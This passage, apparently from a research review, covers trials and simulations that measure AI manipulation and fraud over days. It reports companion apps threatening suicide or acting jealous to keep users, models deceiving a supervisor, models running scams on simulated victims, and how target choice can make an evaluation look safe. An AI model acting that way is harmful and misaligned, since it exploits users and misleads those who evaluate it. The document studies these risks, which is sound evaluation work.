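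Participants described companions that followed almost every reply with another question, repeatedly asked whether the user loved them, and acted jealous of real boyfriends. One woman's companion would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more. Another woman had decided to delete her app, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up, which left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

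Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. They conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows what the companions did more clearly than why they did it. The companion that threatened suicide was a character created by another user and based on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part. Chen and Hiniker had no access to the companies' decisions, and several participants were using general assistants such as ChatGPT, which often end replies with a question.

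A sample of sixteen people can show that something happens and suggest what a larger study should look for, but it can't show how common it is. Even if the sample were random, one suicide threat among 16 users would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some people who had posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. The study had no comparison group, such as people in new human relationships, who can be jealous and needy too.

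*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same 16 people, gives a less one-sided picture. Thirteen had conflicts with their companions. Some participants gradually relied on the AI less after their exams ended or their social lives improved, so a companion's attempts to keep a user don't always work. One participant was upset because his companion answered "Goodnight" with only "Goodnight".

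Separation distress rose over the month-long experiment with warmer and colder AIs, but this does not by itself show dependence, because people also grieve for relationships that were good for them. The way a relationship ends may also affect how people react. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users felt less loss if they had advance notice, especially if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of five Reddit forums, found that reactions depended on whom users held responsible for the loss and whether they thought it was final. If a trial ends one group's conversations without notice, researchers could mistake the shock for dependence.

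A better sign of harm is that someone wants to stop using the companion but doesn't. At the end of the paid period, researchers could privately ask participants whether they would like to give up the companion, then leave it available for two more weeks without payment. For a random half of participants, the companion would accept a goodbye at once; for the rest, it would respond as the commercial product normally does, but with threats and other dangerous replies blocked. The outcome would be the share of people who said they wanted to stop but were still talking to the companion two weeks later. It would leave out people who wanted to continue and did, since they may just like the companion.

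## Designing and analysing a multi-day trial with people

In the seven-day trial of AI and human partners, every request came on the last day, so nobody knows how many participants would have agreed on the first. To find out whether building up to a request in stages makes people more likely to agree, researchers need to vary the timing of the request, the partner's plan and the kind of partner separately. They also need to count the people who drop out, because if the less trusting participants leave, the group will seem easier to influence than it was at the start.

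### Five groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign adults to five groups. Each participant chats by text with one partner, who eventually suggests putting £2 of bonus money into a poor savings scheme. The partner words the request the same way in every group.

| Group | Partner | Contact before the request | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | AI | 7 minutes on day 1 | First day of the staged plan |
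| Long session | AI | 98 minutes on day 1 | Whole staged plan in one sitting |
| Friendly | AI | 7 minutes a day for 14 days | None |
| Staged | AI | 7 minutes a day for 14 days | Staged plan |
| Human | Person | 7 minutes a day for 14 days | Staged plan |

Under the staged plan, the partner moves from small talk to personal subjects, mentions the savings scheme in passing and later asks the participant to join. The friendly AI has no such plan. The researchers add the request to its instructions only on day 14, so it cannot have used its earlier messages to prepare the participant for the request.

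| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Staged and long session | Does spreading the same minutes over days raise compliance? |
| Staged and friendly | Does the plan add anything to two weeks of friendly contact? |
| Staged and human | Is the AI more persuasive than a person with the same plan? |
| Staged and brief | How much do the extra contact and the plan add together? |

If the staged group complies more often than the brief group but no more often than the friendly one, two weeks of friendly contact would be enough to make people easier to influence. A developer who searched the AI's instructions for a manipulative plan would then miss the danger. If the staged group complies no more often than the long-session group, a single long conversation could replace two weeks of contact, which would make testing much cheaper.

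Ninety-eight minutes of chat is tiring, and a tired participant might agree just to leave, so the long-session group should have a break before the request. The staged group has time between sessions to look up the scheme or mention it to a relative. Researchers shouldn't prevent this, because it is part of the effect of spreading out the contact, but they should ask participants afterwards whether they did either.

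Some trials include a group with no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes one with 1,400 American adults. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, and a fourth only filled in the first and last surveys. Such a group helps to show whether loneliness would have changed anyway, but it can't show much about compliance because its members have no AI partner to make the request.

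### A fair comparison with people

An AI can write faster than a person, which alone may make it more persuasive. In the single conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

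Those conversations were arguments about policy, where more text means more facts. Speed may matter less in a friendship, or it may matter for other reasons, such as because quick replies seem attentive. Researchers need to match the pace only if they are studying the model's words rather than what a fraudster could achieve with the model.

Matching the AI's text length to the debaters' takes some work, because the models followed their length targets only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day to correct the running average. If the debaters average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the target for the rest is (54 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 50 words. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from passing off an AI's text as their own. This would be harder to enforce in a trial on participants' usual messaging apps.

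The human group needs many partners, because one charming or reserved person could otherwise decide the result. Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model accounts for some persuaders being better than others. Suppose 5% of the variation in compliance comes from differences between partners. If ten partners talk to 20 participants each, the 200 participants provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones. With 40 partners and five participants each, the figure is about 167. Either way, at 98 minutes per participant, the partners spend about 327 hours in total.

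### One request each, on a random day

Asking the same people on day 1 and again on day 14 would be cheaper, but the first request could change the answer to the second. Agreeing once could make a second yes more likely through the foot-in-the-door effect, which *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) lists among common persuasion strategies. Refusing could also affect the second answer by making the participant feel wary or guilty.

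Each participant should therefore receive one request, on a day the researchers draw at random at enrolment. In a larger version of the staged group, they could use days 1, 4, 7 and 14. The partner follows the same daily plan for everyone until the request, so people asked on day 4 have had the same first four days as people asked on day 14. If compliance rises steeply by day 4 and then levels off, later trials can be short.

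Staff should not reschedule the request because a participant seems cold that day. Waiting for a better moment will itself raise compliance in the late groups. The only exception should be distress, in which case the partner makes no request and the researchers report the case separately.

Participants shouldn't know which day is their last, or they may think the request is the study's final task, as some may have in the trial by Gressel and colleagues. Researchers could tell them that the study lasts up to three weeks and end each person's contact soon after the request.

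For the main result, counting how many people agree is safer than averaging what they give. In the 300 donation conversations analysed in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, the median donation was $0.25 and the mean was $39.74, so a few very large figures must have dominated the average.

### Questions that raise suspicion

Researchers want to track how trust grows, but asking about it every day could reveal the purpose of the study. A participant who believes that "Anna" is a person may become suspicious after the third survey on how far they trust her. Kirk and colleagues and Carrillo and colleagues could ask every week because they were not presenting an AI as a person.

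Surveying people only once, at the end, avoids this problem, but agreeing to a request may change how they rate the partner. As a compromise, researchers can survey a random quarter of each group on day 1, midway and just before the request, mixing the trust items into routine questions about the app. They survey the other participants only after the request. If the surveyed quarter complies less often than the rest, the difference estimates how much the early surveys reduced compliance.

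Surveying participants can't replace asking them to do something, such as pay money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated. The AI partner that raises trust the most may therefore not be the one that gets people to pay.

In a disguised trial, researchers also need to know who suspected an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask, because most participants had several conversations and the question might have influenced the later ones. Gressel and colleagues asked only after revealing that one partner was an AI. The best time to ask is probably between the request and the reveal, starting with an open question about whether anything seemed odd. Researchers should also ask participants who had a human partner. If 45%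 of people with an AI partner guess that it was an AI, and 40% of people with a human partner guess the same, participants could barely tell them apart.

Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would be a mistake. People have more chances to notice an AI in two weeks of contact than in seven minutes, so dropping those who guessed correctly would remove more of the sceptics from the two-week groups than from the brief group.

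### Model updates and forgotten names

A company can change or withdraw a hosted model during a trial. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using a model with public weights, which anyone can store and run again, but such a model may be weaker than the ones people actually use. Researchers who need a hosted model should request a fixed version, save all its instructions and settings, and enrol people into every group each week, so that an unexpected update affects the groups about equally.

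Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4o as a backup when Claude was unavailable, so some participants may have talked to two models under one name. Recording which model wrote each message would let researchers check whether the switch affected the result.

Memory errors like those in the seven-day trial happen mainly in the groups with longer contact. Researchers can reduce them by having staff test the system for two weeks before the trial and by checking the AI's daily summaries against the conversations. They should report the errors that remain, but keep the affected participants in the analysis. A fraudster's AI would make mistakes too, and excluding these participants would make multi-day contact look more effective than it is.

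Even with a stable partner, a trial differs from ordinary life. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that scheduled sessions increase dropout, and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their chats. Letting participants choose when to write would help with the first problem. Recording affects every group, but people may forget about it over two weeks, which could by itself make participants in the longer groups more open.

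### People who leave

Suppose 200 people receive the request on day 1 and 20 of them comply (10%). Another 200 are assigned to receive it on day 14, but 60 leave before then, and 42 of the remaining 140 comply. Out of all 200 assigned to the late request, 21% complied, a gain of 11 points over day 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 18. Counting only the 140 who stayed would raise the late rate to 30% and the gain to 20 points. But the 60 who left presumably included many who disliked or distrusted the partner, and the day 1 group still contains people like them.

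The daily hazard of compliance makes the difference between the two rates explicit. It is the chance that someone complies on a given day if they have neither complied nor left before it:

h(t) = P(comply on day t given neither compliance nor exit before t)

Exit is a competing event, meaning one that makes the outcome of interest impossible, because a person who has stopped talking to the partner can't say yes to it. Let e(t) be the corresponding hazard of exit. *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks* gives the general definitions. In this case, the share of people who have neither complied nor left by the end of day t is

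S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t) − e(t)), starting from S(0) = 1

and the share of everyone assigned who have complied by then is

C(t) = h(1)S(0) + h(2)S(1) + … + h(t)S(t − 1)

In the example, nobody can comply before day 14, when 70% of the group remain and the hazard is 30%. So C(14) = 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%.

Survival software can easily give the other answer, 30%. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate how long people go without an event, would give this figure if the researchers entered the 60 leavers as people with an unknown outcome. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* distinguishes it from the cumulative incidence, which is the chance that the event happens by a given time without a competing event happening first. The cumulative incidence here is 21%.

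Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) explain in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that the two rates measure different things. The 21% is the rate when people are free to leave. The 30% estimates what the rate would be if nobody could leave, and it is valid only if those who left would have complied as often as those who stayed. Real people can leave a chat, so the 21% is usually the better guide to risk.

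The effect on people who stay also matters, because fraudsters concentrate on them. About 140 people in the day 1 group would presumably have stayed for two weeks, but nobody knows which. If all 20 people who complied on day 1 were among those 140, their day 1 compliance rate was 14%, and if none were, it was zero. The gain for people who would stay is therefore between about 16 and 30 points, before allowing for chance. The 20-point figure could be right for this group, but it can't be confirmed from the data. This calculation is an example of Lee bounds, which Hackenburg and colleagues used to check that unequal dropout didn't explain the AI's advantage.

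Young and colleagues warn that comparing groups by their hazards on each day generally doesn't show cause and effect. Suppose each group has 100 trusting people, of whom 40% would comply with any partner, and 100 wary people, of whom 10% would. A polite partner keeps all 200 and gets 50 to comply, a hazard of 25%. A pushy partner drives away 80 wary people and gets 42 of the remaining 120 to comply, a hazard of 35%. The pushy partner has the higher hazard even though it made no one more compliant and got fewer people to comply overall.

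The analysis works only if researchers know whether people who disappeared chose to end the relationship or dropped out for another reason, such as a broken phone. If 10 of the 60 people who left gave no explanation, the late group's rate could be between 21% and 26%. A button could let participants end contact with the partner while staying in the study on full pay, which would also give them a freedom that the seven-day trial lacked.

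Daily hazards are most useful when people can comply on any day. For example, the savings scheme could be open in the study app from the start, and the researchers could record when each person joined. This would also capture targets who ask to invest unprompted. A falling hazard wouldn't prove that the partner had lost its influence, since the most willing people may have joined first.

If participants can pay more than once, counting continues after their first payment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (2022) extends the same reasoning to repeated events. A simple measure is the average number of payments per person assigned, where people who leave are counted as making no further payments.

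### How many participants

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 21%, this gives 166 people. Eighty percent power means that four in five such trials would find a significant difference if those are the true rates. The 21% already counts leavers as people who didn't comply, so researchers don't need to replace them. Researchers need to enrol extra people only to cover participants whose outcome they never learn.

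A trial with several main comparisons needs a stricter significance threshold, and with three comparisons each group needs about 222 people. Detecting smaller effects requires much larger groups. If two weeks of friendly contact led to 16% compliance and the staged plan to 21%, detecting the difference would take about 943 people in each group. A trial with 200 per group could therefore show that late requests work better but not whether the staged plan contributed.

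Researchers with a limited budget could keep only two groups, use the same disclosed AI and plan in both, and make the request on day 1 in one group and day 7 in the other. If they expect the same rates as in the example, they need about 332 people in total. This version tests whether a week of contact raises compliance among everyone who starts. It can't separate the effect of the extra minutes from that of the extra days, or the effect of the plan from that of the friendliness, but there would be less reason to study those if the week made no difference.

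A much smaller trial risks missing a real effect. With 50 people per group, a trial would reliably detect an increase from 10% only if it reached about 32% or more. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had only 53 participants, of whom 47 returned about two weeks later. Its main tests compared each person's ratings with their own earlier ones and assumed a large effect, so by the study's own calculation 35 people were enough. A trial can't make that before-and-after comparison if each person can receive the request only once.

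### Consent and monitoring

Ethics boards distinguish between withholding information and giving false information. Radford University's *Deception in Research* calls the first incomplete disclosure and the second deception. Not telling participants the purpose of a savings scheme is incomplete disclosure, but telling them that an AI is a person is deception. Brown University advises researchers to tell participants beforehand that some parts of the study will be explained only after it ends. Participants who agree to this have accepted some secrecy, but may not have imagined that the study would involve a fake friendship.

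American rules exempt some low-risk experiments from full review. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* page says the exemption covers interventions that are brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting impact. It allows deception about the nature or purposes of the research only if participants agree to it in advance. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government, says the exemption is for studies where review would add little protection. Two weeks of daily contact with a disguised AI is hard to call brief, and participants could be hurt when it ends, so a full review is appropriate. The federal rules mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). An AI company that pays for its own trial may therefore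 need to seek independent review voluntarily.

The two longer trials show what safeguards can look like with and without a disguise.

| Safeguard | Gressel and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | AI posing as human, and a staff member | Disclosed AI |
| Consent | Participants accepted that some elements would stay undisclosed | Informed consent |
| Screening | Risk of acute distress | Attention and engagement |
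| Monitoring | Keyword alerts and twice-daily review by staff | Continuous monitoring and a "Report Harm" button |
| Ending | Written reveal during the final survey, with the option to delete data | Weekly debriefs, then a full explanation and resources |

Gressel and colleagues sorted alerts into three levels. After a moderate alert, staff would pause both chats and phone the participant that day to offer them the chance to withdraw. After a severe one, they would end the session and refer the participant to campus counselling. The staff rehearsed a severe case beforehand but never had to use these rules. None of the 32 participants had a serious reaction, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

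The ethics board accepted the trial as minimal risk because people already face uncertainty about who they are talking to online. That reasoning is lenient, since ordinary strangers online aren't usually following a university's instructions to win someone's trust. A larger or longer trial would need stronger evidence than this comparison.

Keyword alerts for anxiety or self-harm would probably miss growing attachment, so staff could also end a participant's contact with the AI if the participant offers their own money, cancels plans in order to chat or proposes meeting. An independent monitor could pause enrolment if, say, two of the first 50 people had a serious reaction.

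Reading every chat takes a lot of staff time. If staff spend two minutes on each participant's conversation twice a day, reviewing 600 participants takes 40 hours a day. Enrolling 60 people at a time would cut this to four hours and let the researchers learn from problems in the early groups.

It makes sense to screen out people who are recently bereaved, severely distressed or recovering from fraud, to protect them. The trial may then underestimate the danger to these people, and the researchers should say so when they report a low rate of harm.

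### Ending a false friendship

Gressel and colleagues revealed the deception in their seven-day trial with a scripted message. One participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The person had enjoyed the conversations, so a debriefing has to do more than correct a false belief. For a two-week trial, a call from a trained member of staff would be better, because the caller could hear how the participant took the news.

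Staff should make the debriefing call within a day of the last conversation. They should explain why the researchers used deception, make clear that agreeing to the request didn't mean the person was stupid, and offer to delete the person's data. Akbulut and colleagues ended their one-session studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which confirms that participants have understood what was false. A quiz can't show whether participants feel humiliated, so staff need to ask them separately.

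People who leave early need the same explanation. Without it, they would go on believing that the partner was a real person, and they may have left because that partner upset them. Researchers should collect contact details at enrolment and get permission to use them after a withdrawal. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* calls for a debriefing timeline from applicants, and that timeline should cover people who leave early.

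A chance to say goodbye may help, but it can also go badly. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 15.8% of participants felt worse about it after saying goodbye to the coldest AI, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. In a disguised trial, it seems wrong to let the AI say an affectionate farewell in its false identity just before the reveal. Researchers could instead offer participants a last conversation with the AI after the reveal, though nobody appears to have tested whether this comforts people.

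Staff should contact participants again after a week, a month and three months to ask about mood, shame and trust in other people. Comparing the two-week groups with the brief group would show whether the longer deception did more lasting damage. These follow-ups can't measure how long the AI's influence would have lasted, because participants will already know about the deception. Delaying the reveal for months to find out would be indefensible.

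The conversations need protection. Hackenburg and colleagues release only a few example transcripts, partly because text labelled with how far it changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. Gressel and colleagues also withhold their agent's code and prompts from the public. If a trial uses voice messages, the American Psychological Association's standards, as reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, allow researchers who use deception to wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use the recordings. Participants who refuse should be able to have their recordings deleted.

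### The case against deception

Some critics would say that such trials should not deceive people at all, because a manipulative partner bypasses the participant's judgement. The research is meant to help prevent that wrong, and an apology afterwards doesn't undo it. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) adds that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. This condition is hard to meet, since many people would presumably decline to spend two weeks befriending a program designed to mislead them about money.

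Gressel and colleagues asked participants whether knowing about the AI would have changed their responses, but someone could answer yes and still have been glad to take part. Before the trial, researchers could describe all of it to a separate sample from the same population and ask whether they would join. If a third said no, the trial would probably enrol many people against their wishes.

Defenders of disguising the AI can reply that the stakes in a trial are tiny compared with what fraud victims lose. The University of Arizona also requires that no method without deception could answer the research question. A study of whether an AI can pass as human for a week meets that requirement, but researchers can test whether a request works better on day 14 than on day 1 using an AI that participants know is an AI.

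A trial with a disclosed AI would give direct evidence about companion apps. If late requests worked better even when people knew their partner was software, it would be reasonable to worry more about a disguised AI. If they didn't, they might still work better for a disguised AI, because people may hold back from a machine. Participants would still be deceived about the AI's plan to recommend a bad scheme, but they would not lose a friend they had believed to be human.

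Another option is advance consent to possible deception. Everyone learns at enrolment that their partner may be a person or an AI and may mislead them, and only people who accept this take part. The warning could weaken the effect researchers want to measure. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI were better protected than those who didn't. The two-week groups would also have longer to think about the warning than the brief group, which could hide a real benefit of staging.

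Still, many people know that a stranger online could be an AI, so a trial with a mild warning may be closer to ordinary life than one in which a university assures participants that their partner is human. Researchers could estimate the warning's effect by reminding a random half of participants about it shortly before the request.

The sensible order is to start with an AI that participants know is an AI, and to use a disguised one, with advance consent, only if the first trial leaves open a question that matters for fraud. Deceiving participants without that consent would be hard to justify in a trial of timing, because a trial with a disclosed AI can test timing first.

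## Replacing people with simulated targets

Even a two-group trial with a disclosed AI takes at least a week and needs hundreds of people, and the developer may release a newer model before the results are ready. Researchers can instead use a simulated target, a language model that plays the person being influenced. This lets them run the test without deceiving anyone, fit months of messages into a few hours, and repeat everything with each new model, all at low cost. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) ran 1,200 simulated scam conversations for about $18.

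Researchers can also save a simulated target on day 7, make a request to one copy, and let another copy keep chatting until day 14 before making the request. People can't be copied, so a human trial needs a separate group for each request day.

The catch is that the results only matter if the model responds roughly as a person would.

### How a simulated relationship works

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, built the clearest example of the necessary machinery, although it simulates an office instead of a fraud. One model works through 14 linked consulting tasks, and a second model supervises it and keeps track of how far it trusts the first. A multi-day fraud test could use a similar loop:

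1. Researchers give the target a persona (age, job, savings, friends) and a private state that the partner can't see. The supervisor's state consists of three numbers between -1 and 1, for trust, satisfaction and comfort, which all start at 0.
2. The tested model, playing the partner, writes a message.
3. The target replies in character or stays silent.
4. The program updates the target's state and memory. The supervisor's memory keeps recent exchanges word for word and older ones as summaries.
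5. The program moves the clock forward and applies whatever happened in the meantime.
6. The relationship ends when the target pays, breaks off contact or reaches the last day.
7. A separate judge reads the whole record and scores it.

The passage of time is the hardest part to simulate. Labeling the next message "Day 8" doesn't give the target any experiences since day 7, so the program has to generate them. Xu and colleagues' random events could be adapted for this. Before each task, their program may introduce a complication, such as missing data or an impatient investor, at one of four levels of pressure. In a fraud simulation, the event might be a warning from the target's sister or a lonely weekend.

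The update rules limit what a simulation can show. Suppose researchers write a rule that trust rises with every friendly message and that the target pays once trust reaches a certain level. Late requests will then work better than early ones, but only because the researchers wrote the rule that way.

### Five systems, none with a calendar

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired eight models with one another as scammer and victim. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which 10 fraudulent agents approached 100 ordinary ones, built trust in private chats and asked for money. Squire's models played sellers who wanted an advance fee for delivering free furniture.

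In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute sent each model fixed series of requests from would-be fraudsters, including one planning a romance scam. They graded how useful the answers were and did not simulate a target.

| Study | Length of one run | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
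| Yuan and colleagues | Up to 10 turns | 8 models, 18,648 conversations | 4.1% of scams succeeded in Chinese and 5.4% in English |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 linked tasks, up to 3 attempts each | 11 models, 20 runs each | 21% to 79% of interactions were deceptive, depending on the model |
| Ren and colleagues | Private chats of up to 40 rounds | 16 models, 110 agents per main simulation | 0% to 76.5% of private chats ended in fraud, depending on the fraudster's model |
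| Mai and colleagues | 12 fixed prompts | 14 models, 1,674 runs | 88.5% of answers were refusals or too generic to use |
| Squire | Up to 12 turns | 10 models, 1,200 conversations | 61% ended with the buyer paying in advance |

None of these systems represents days passing. Xu and colleagues' project moves from early research to a launch plan, and Ren and colleagues' network runs in time steps. In both, events happen in order and the agents remember earlier ones. The other three are just conversations, some of them not very long. Half of the buyers who paid Squire's sellers did so by about the third turn.

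Squire tested models from the autumn of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5. The other four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do.

The office simulation also measures something different from fraud. A successful fraudster gains trust by deceiving, but models that deceived the supervisor more often ended up less trusted. Xu and colleagues' results show how often models mislead under pressure, and suggest that the supervisor often noticed the deception or at least disliked the work. Their scoring method is still useful for a multi-day test. A judge that read the whole record found 7.1% more deceptive cases than one that read only the step after each complication, although reading more may also lead to more false alarms.

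### Growing trust or more chances

Ren and colleagues' results look like the best evidence from simulations for running long tests. With DeepSeek-R1 as the fraudster, 10.8% of private chats ended in fraud within 5 rounds and 60.2% within 40. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 10.2% to 76.5%. The researchers conclude that longer interactions make targets more vulnerable.

However, the figures for 40 rounds are the same as each model's overall success rate, which suggests that the figures are cumulative. A cumulative rate can only go up. If the chance of success had stayed at 10.8% in every block of five rounds, the share after eight blocks would have been

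1 − (1 − 0.108)⁸ ≈ 60%

This is almost exactly what DeepSeek-R1 achieved, so its results give no sign that the later rounds were more dangerous than the first, only that the fraudster had more chances. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives about 58%, well below the actual 76.5%, so some effect may have built up over those chats. But its rate after 30 rounds was no higher than predicted, and the whole excess came in the last ten.

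### How the target affects the score

About 5% of Yuan and colleagues' scams succeeded, compared with 61% of Squire's. The scams, the models and the instructions given to the simulated victims all differed. Yuan and colleagues told the victim that the situation was potentially suspicious. Squire's instructions described buyers who badly wanted the furniture and listed what it would take to make them pay.

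Squire used four types of buyer in equal numbers. When the seller went along with the scam, the three easier types paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, and the most guarded type paid in 21%. The overall rate of 61% therefore depends on the mix of buyers. With the same sellers, it would have been about 23% if nine in ten buyers had been the most guarded type. Squire says the rates aren't comparable to those of real people.

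Changing the model that plays the target can matter even more. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, Ren and colleagues found that 45.8% of private chats ended in fraud when Qwen-2.5-32B played the ordinary users. With the larger Qwen-2.5-72B in that role, the rate was 9.8%, and with DeepSeek-V3 it was zero. A developer could therefore make a model look harmless by testing it on a simulated target that is harder to manipulate.

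In Squire's study, the same model played both seller and buyer, so a model that played more suspicious buyers would also look like a safer seller. Muse, a model from Meta, sometimes dropped the seller's role and warned the buyer about the scam. In one such conversation, the buyer, also played by Muse, dismissed the warning as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions) and then paid. People also ignore warnings, but not because they mistake them for prompt injections.

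### Simulated and real people compared

In their one-session study, Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind ran the public policy conversations with both human and simulated participants, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the share of the model's responses that contained a manipulative cue.

| Model's instructions | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
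| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation more than doubled both rates but kept them in the same order. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates rose because simulated participants interacted differently from people. Half of the simulated personas were told to resist or challenge the model's suggestions, which may have led it to push harder, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. The comparison covers only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether simulated participants change their minds as people do.

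Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) looked at that second question in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* by asking people for their opinion after every message in a four-turn conversation with GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then went partway back.

The researchers then had several persuaders try to change the opinions of simulated targets. One persuader was a program that only repeated the claim each turn. Against an ordinary language model playing the target, it came second out of six, ahead of four leading models. They didn't try the program on people, but people seem very unlikely to find it so convincing.

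Moore and colleagues also built a more structured target. It stores explicit probabilities for the disputed claim and a few related beliefs, updates them after each message, and then has a language model write the reply. Against this target, the repeating program came last. An AI judge rated the structured target about as human-like as real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), while the ordinary simulated target scored 65.

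A stricter check showed much less difference between the structured and ordinary targets. The researchers started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and compared its outcome with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the structured target, 0.145 for the ordinary one, and 0.151 when one real person's outcome was used to predict another's. A simulator can score better than a real person on this measure without being realistic, because people vary a lot and a simulator that always gives a middling answer will usually be closer to a random person's answer than another random person's would be.

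Results from other comparisons are mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were too cooperative or showed smaller differences between groups than real customers do. It also cites Kirk and colleagues (2026), who found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins. Simulated people may therefore be good enough for some questions, but researchers have to check this for each question.

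### What a simulated target lacks

A man who lives alone may answer a message at midnight because he wants company. A language model simulating him can write that it feels lonely, but a reply doesn't relieve any loneliness, so it doesn't have that reason to come back the next evening. It also doesn't get tired after two hours of pressure. Researchers can add numerical levels of loneliness and fatigue to the simulation, but they then have to decide how much each affects the target's choices, which is often what they wanted to learn.

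A simulated target has no friends or family to warn it unless researchers add them to the simulation. Researchers could add a sister who warns the target on day 9, but unlike a real person, the target would risk nothing by ignoring her and feel no shame about admitting a mistake.

Simulated targets differ from people most clearly when money is involved, because a simulated target loses nothing when it pays. This could make it too willing to pay. It could also be too cautious, because language models are trained on a lot of text about scams and may recognise one from a few familiar phrases. Nobody can tell in advance which error will be larger.

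Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their structured target doesn't model trust in a relationship, which is what a multi-day test most needs, and they leave longer relationships to future work.

### Mistaking refusal for inability

A model can fail to defraud a simulated target because it lacks the ability or because its safety training stops it. The difference matters because a capable model could still commit fraud if someone removed or evaded its safeguards. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, neither the smallest nor the largest Llama 3.1 model defrauded anyone in private chats. The largest often refused by choosing to do nothing, while the smallest more likely lacked the skill.

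Refusals can also be missing from the results. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because those models refused at the first turn. Among the remaining models, about 28% of Chinese conversations and 21% of English ones ended in errors, mostly because a safeguard interrupted them, so the low success rates partly reflect safeguards.

Squire's outcome codes are better because they separate refusing, warning the buyer, and agreeing that the buyer pays nothing until delivery. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only three, but in 88 it let the buyer pay on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the conversations in which Opus protected the buyer. Neither result shows what the models could have done without their safety training.

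Mai and colleagues included two "uncensored" models, which are open models retrained to remove their safeguards. These gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% across all models. The most helpful model on this measure was a small uncensored Llama with 8 billion parameters. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety alignment, not capability, determines misuse risk. That describes these results fairly, but the test measured help with planning and materials, and a small model without safeguards might still be bad at keeping someone's trust for two weeks.

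Developers can test a version of their model with reduced safety training, as Anthropic does for some risks. Outside researchers usually can't, so when a model refuses, they should report the refusal and treat the model's ability to manipulate as unknown. In a multi-day test, they should also record when the model refuses, because one that refuses only when money comes up has already worked to build trust.

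### Dividing the work

Simulations work well for finding failures of memory and consistency, because whether an AI partner contradicts itself doesn't depend on whether the target is a real person. Researchers can have the target mention a daughter's name on day 2 and check whether the partner gets it right on day 12. If a partner makes a serious mistake on 1% of days, about 13% of two-week relationships will contain at least one. A run of 300 simulated relationships of that length would turn up about 39 with such a mistake before any real participant encountered one.

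Xu and colleagues found a failure of this kind in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The supervisor repeatedly told the model to cite its documents properly. The model responded that it had taken in the instruction but kept citing them incorrectly.

Simulations can also help researchers choose which models to test on people. A high score against several different simulated targets is a good reason to run a human trial, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because changing the target cut a score from 45.8% to zero. Only human trials can estimate how many people would comply, or how much a week of friendly contact increases compliance.

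### Checking a simulator against people

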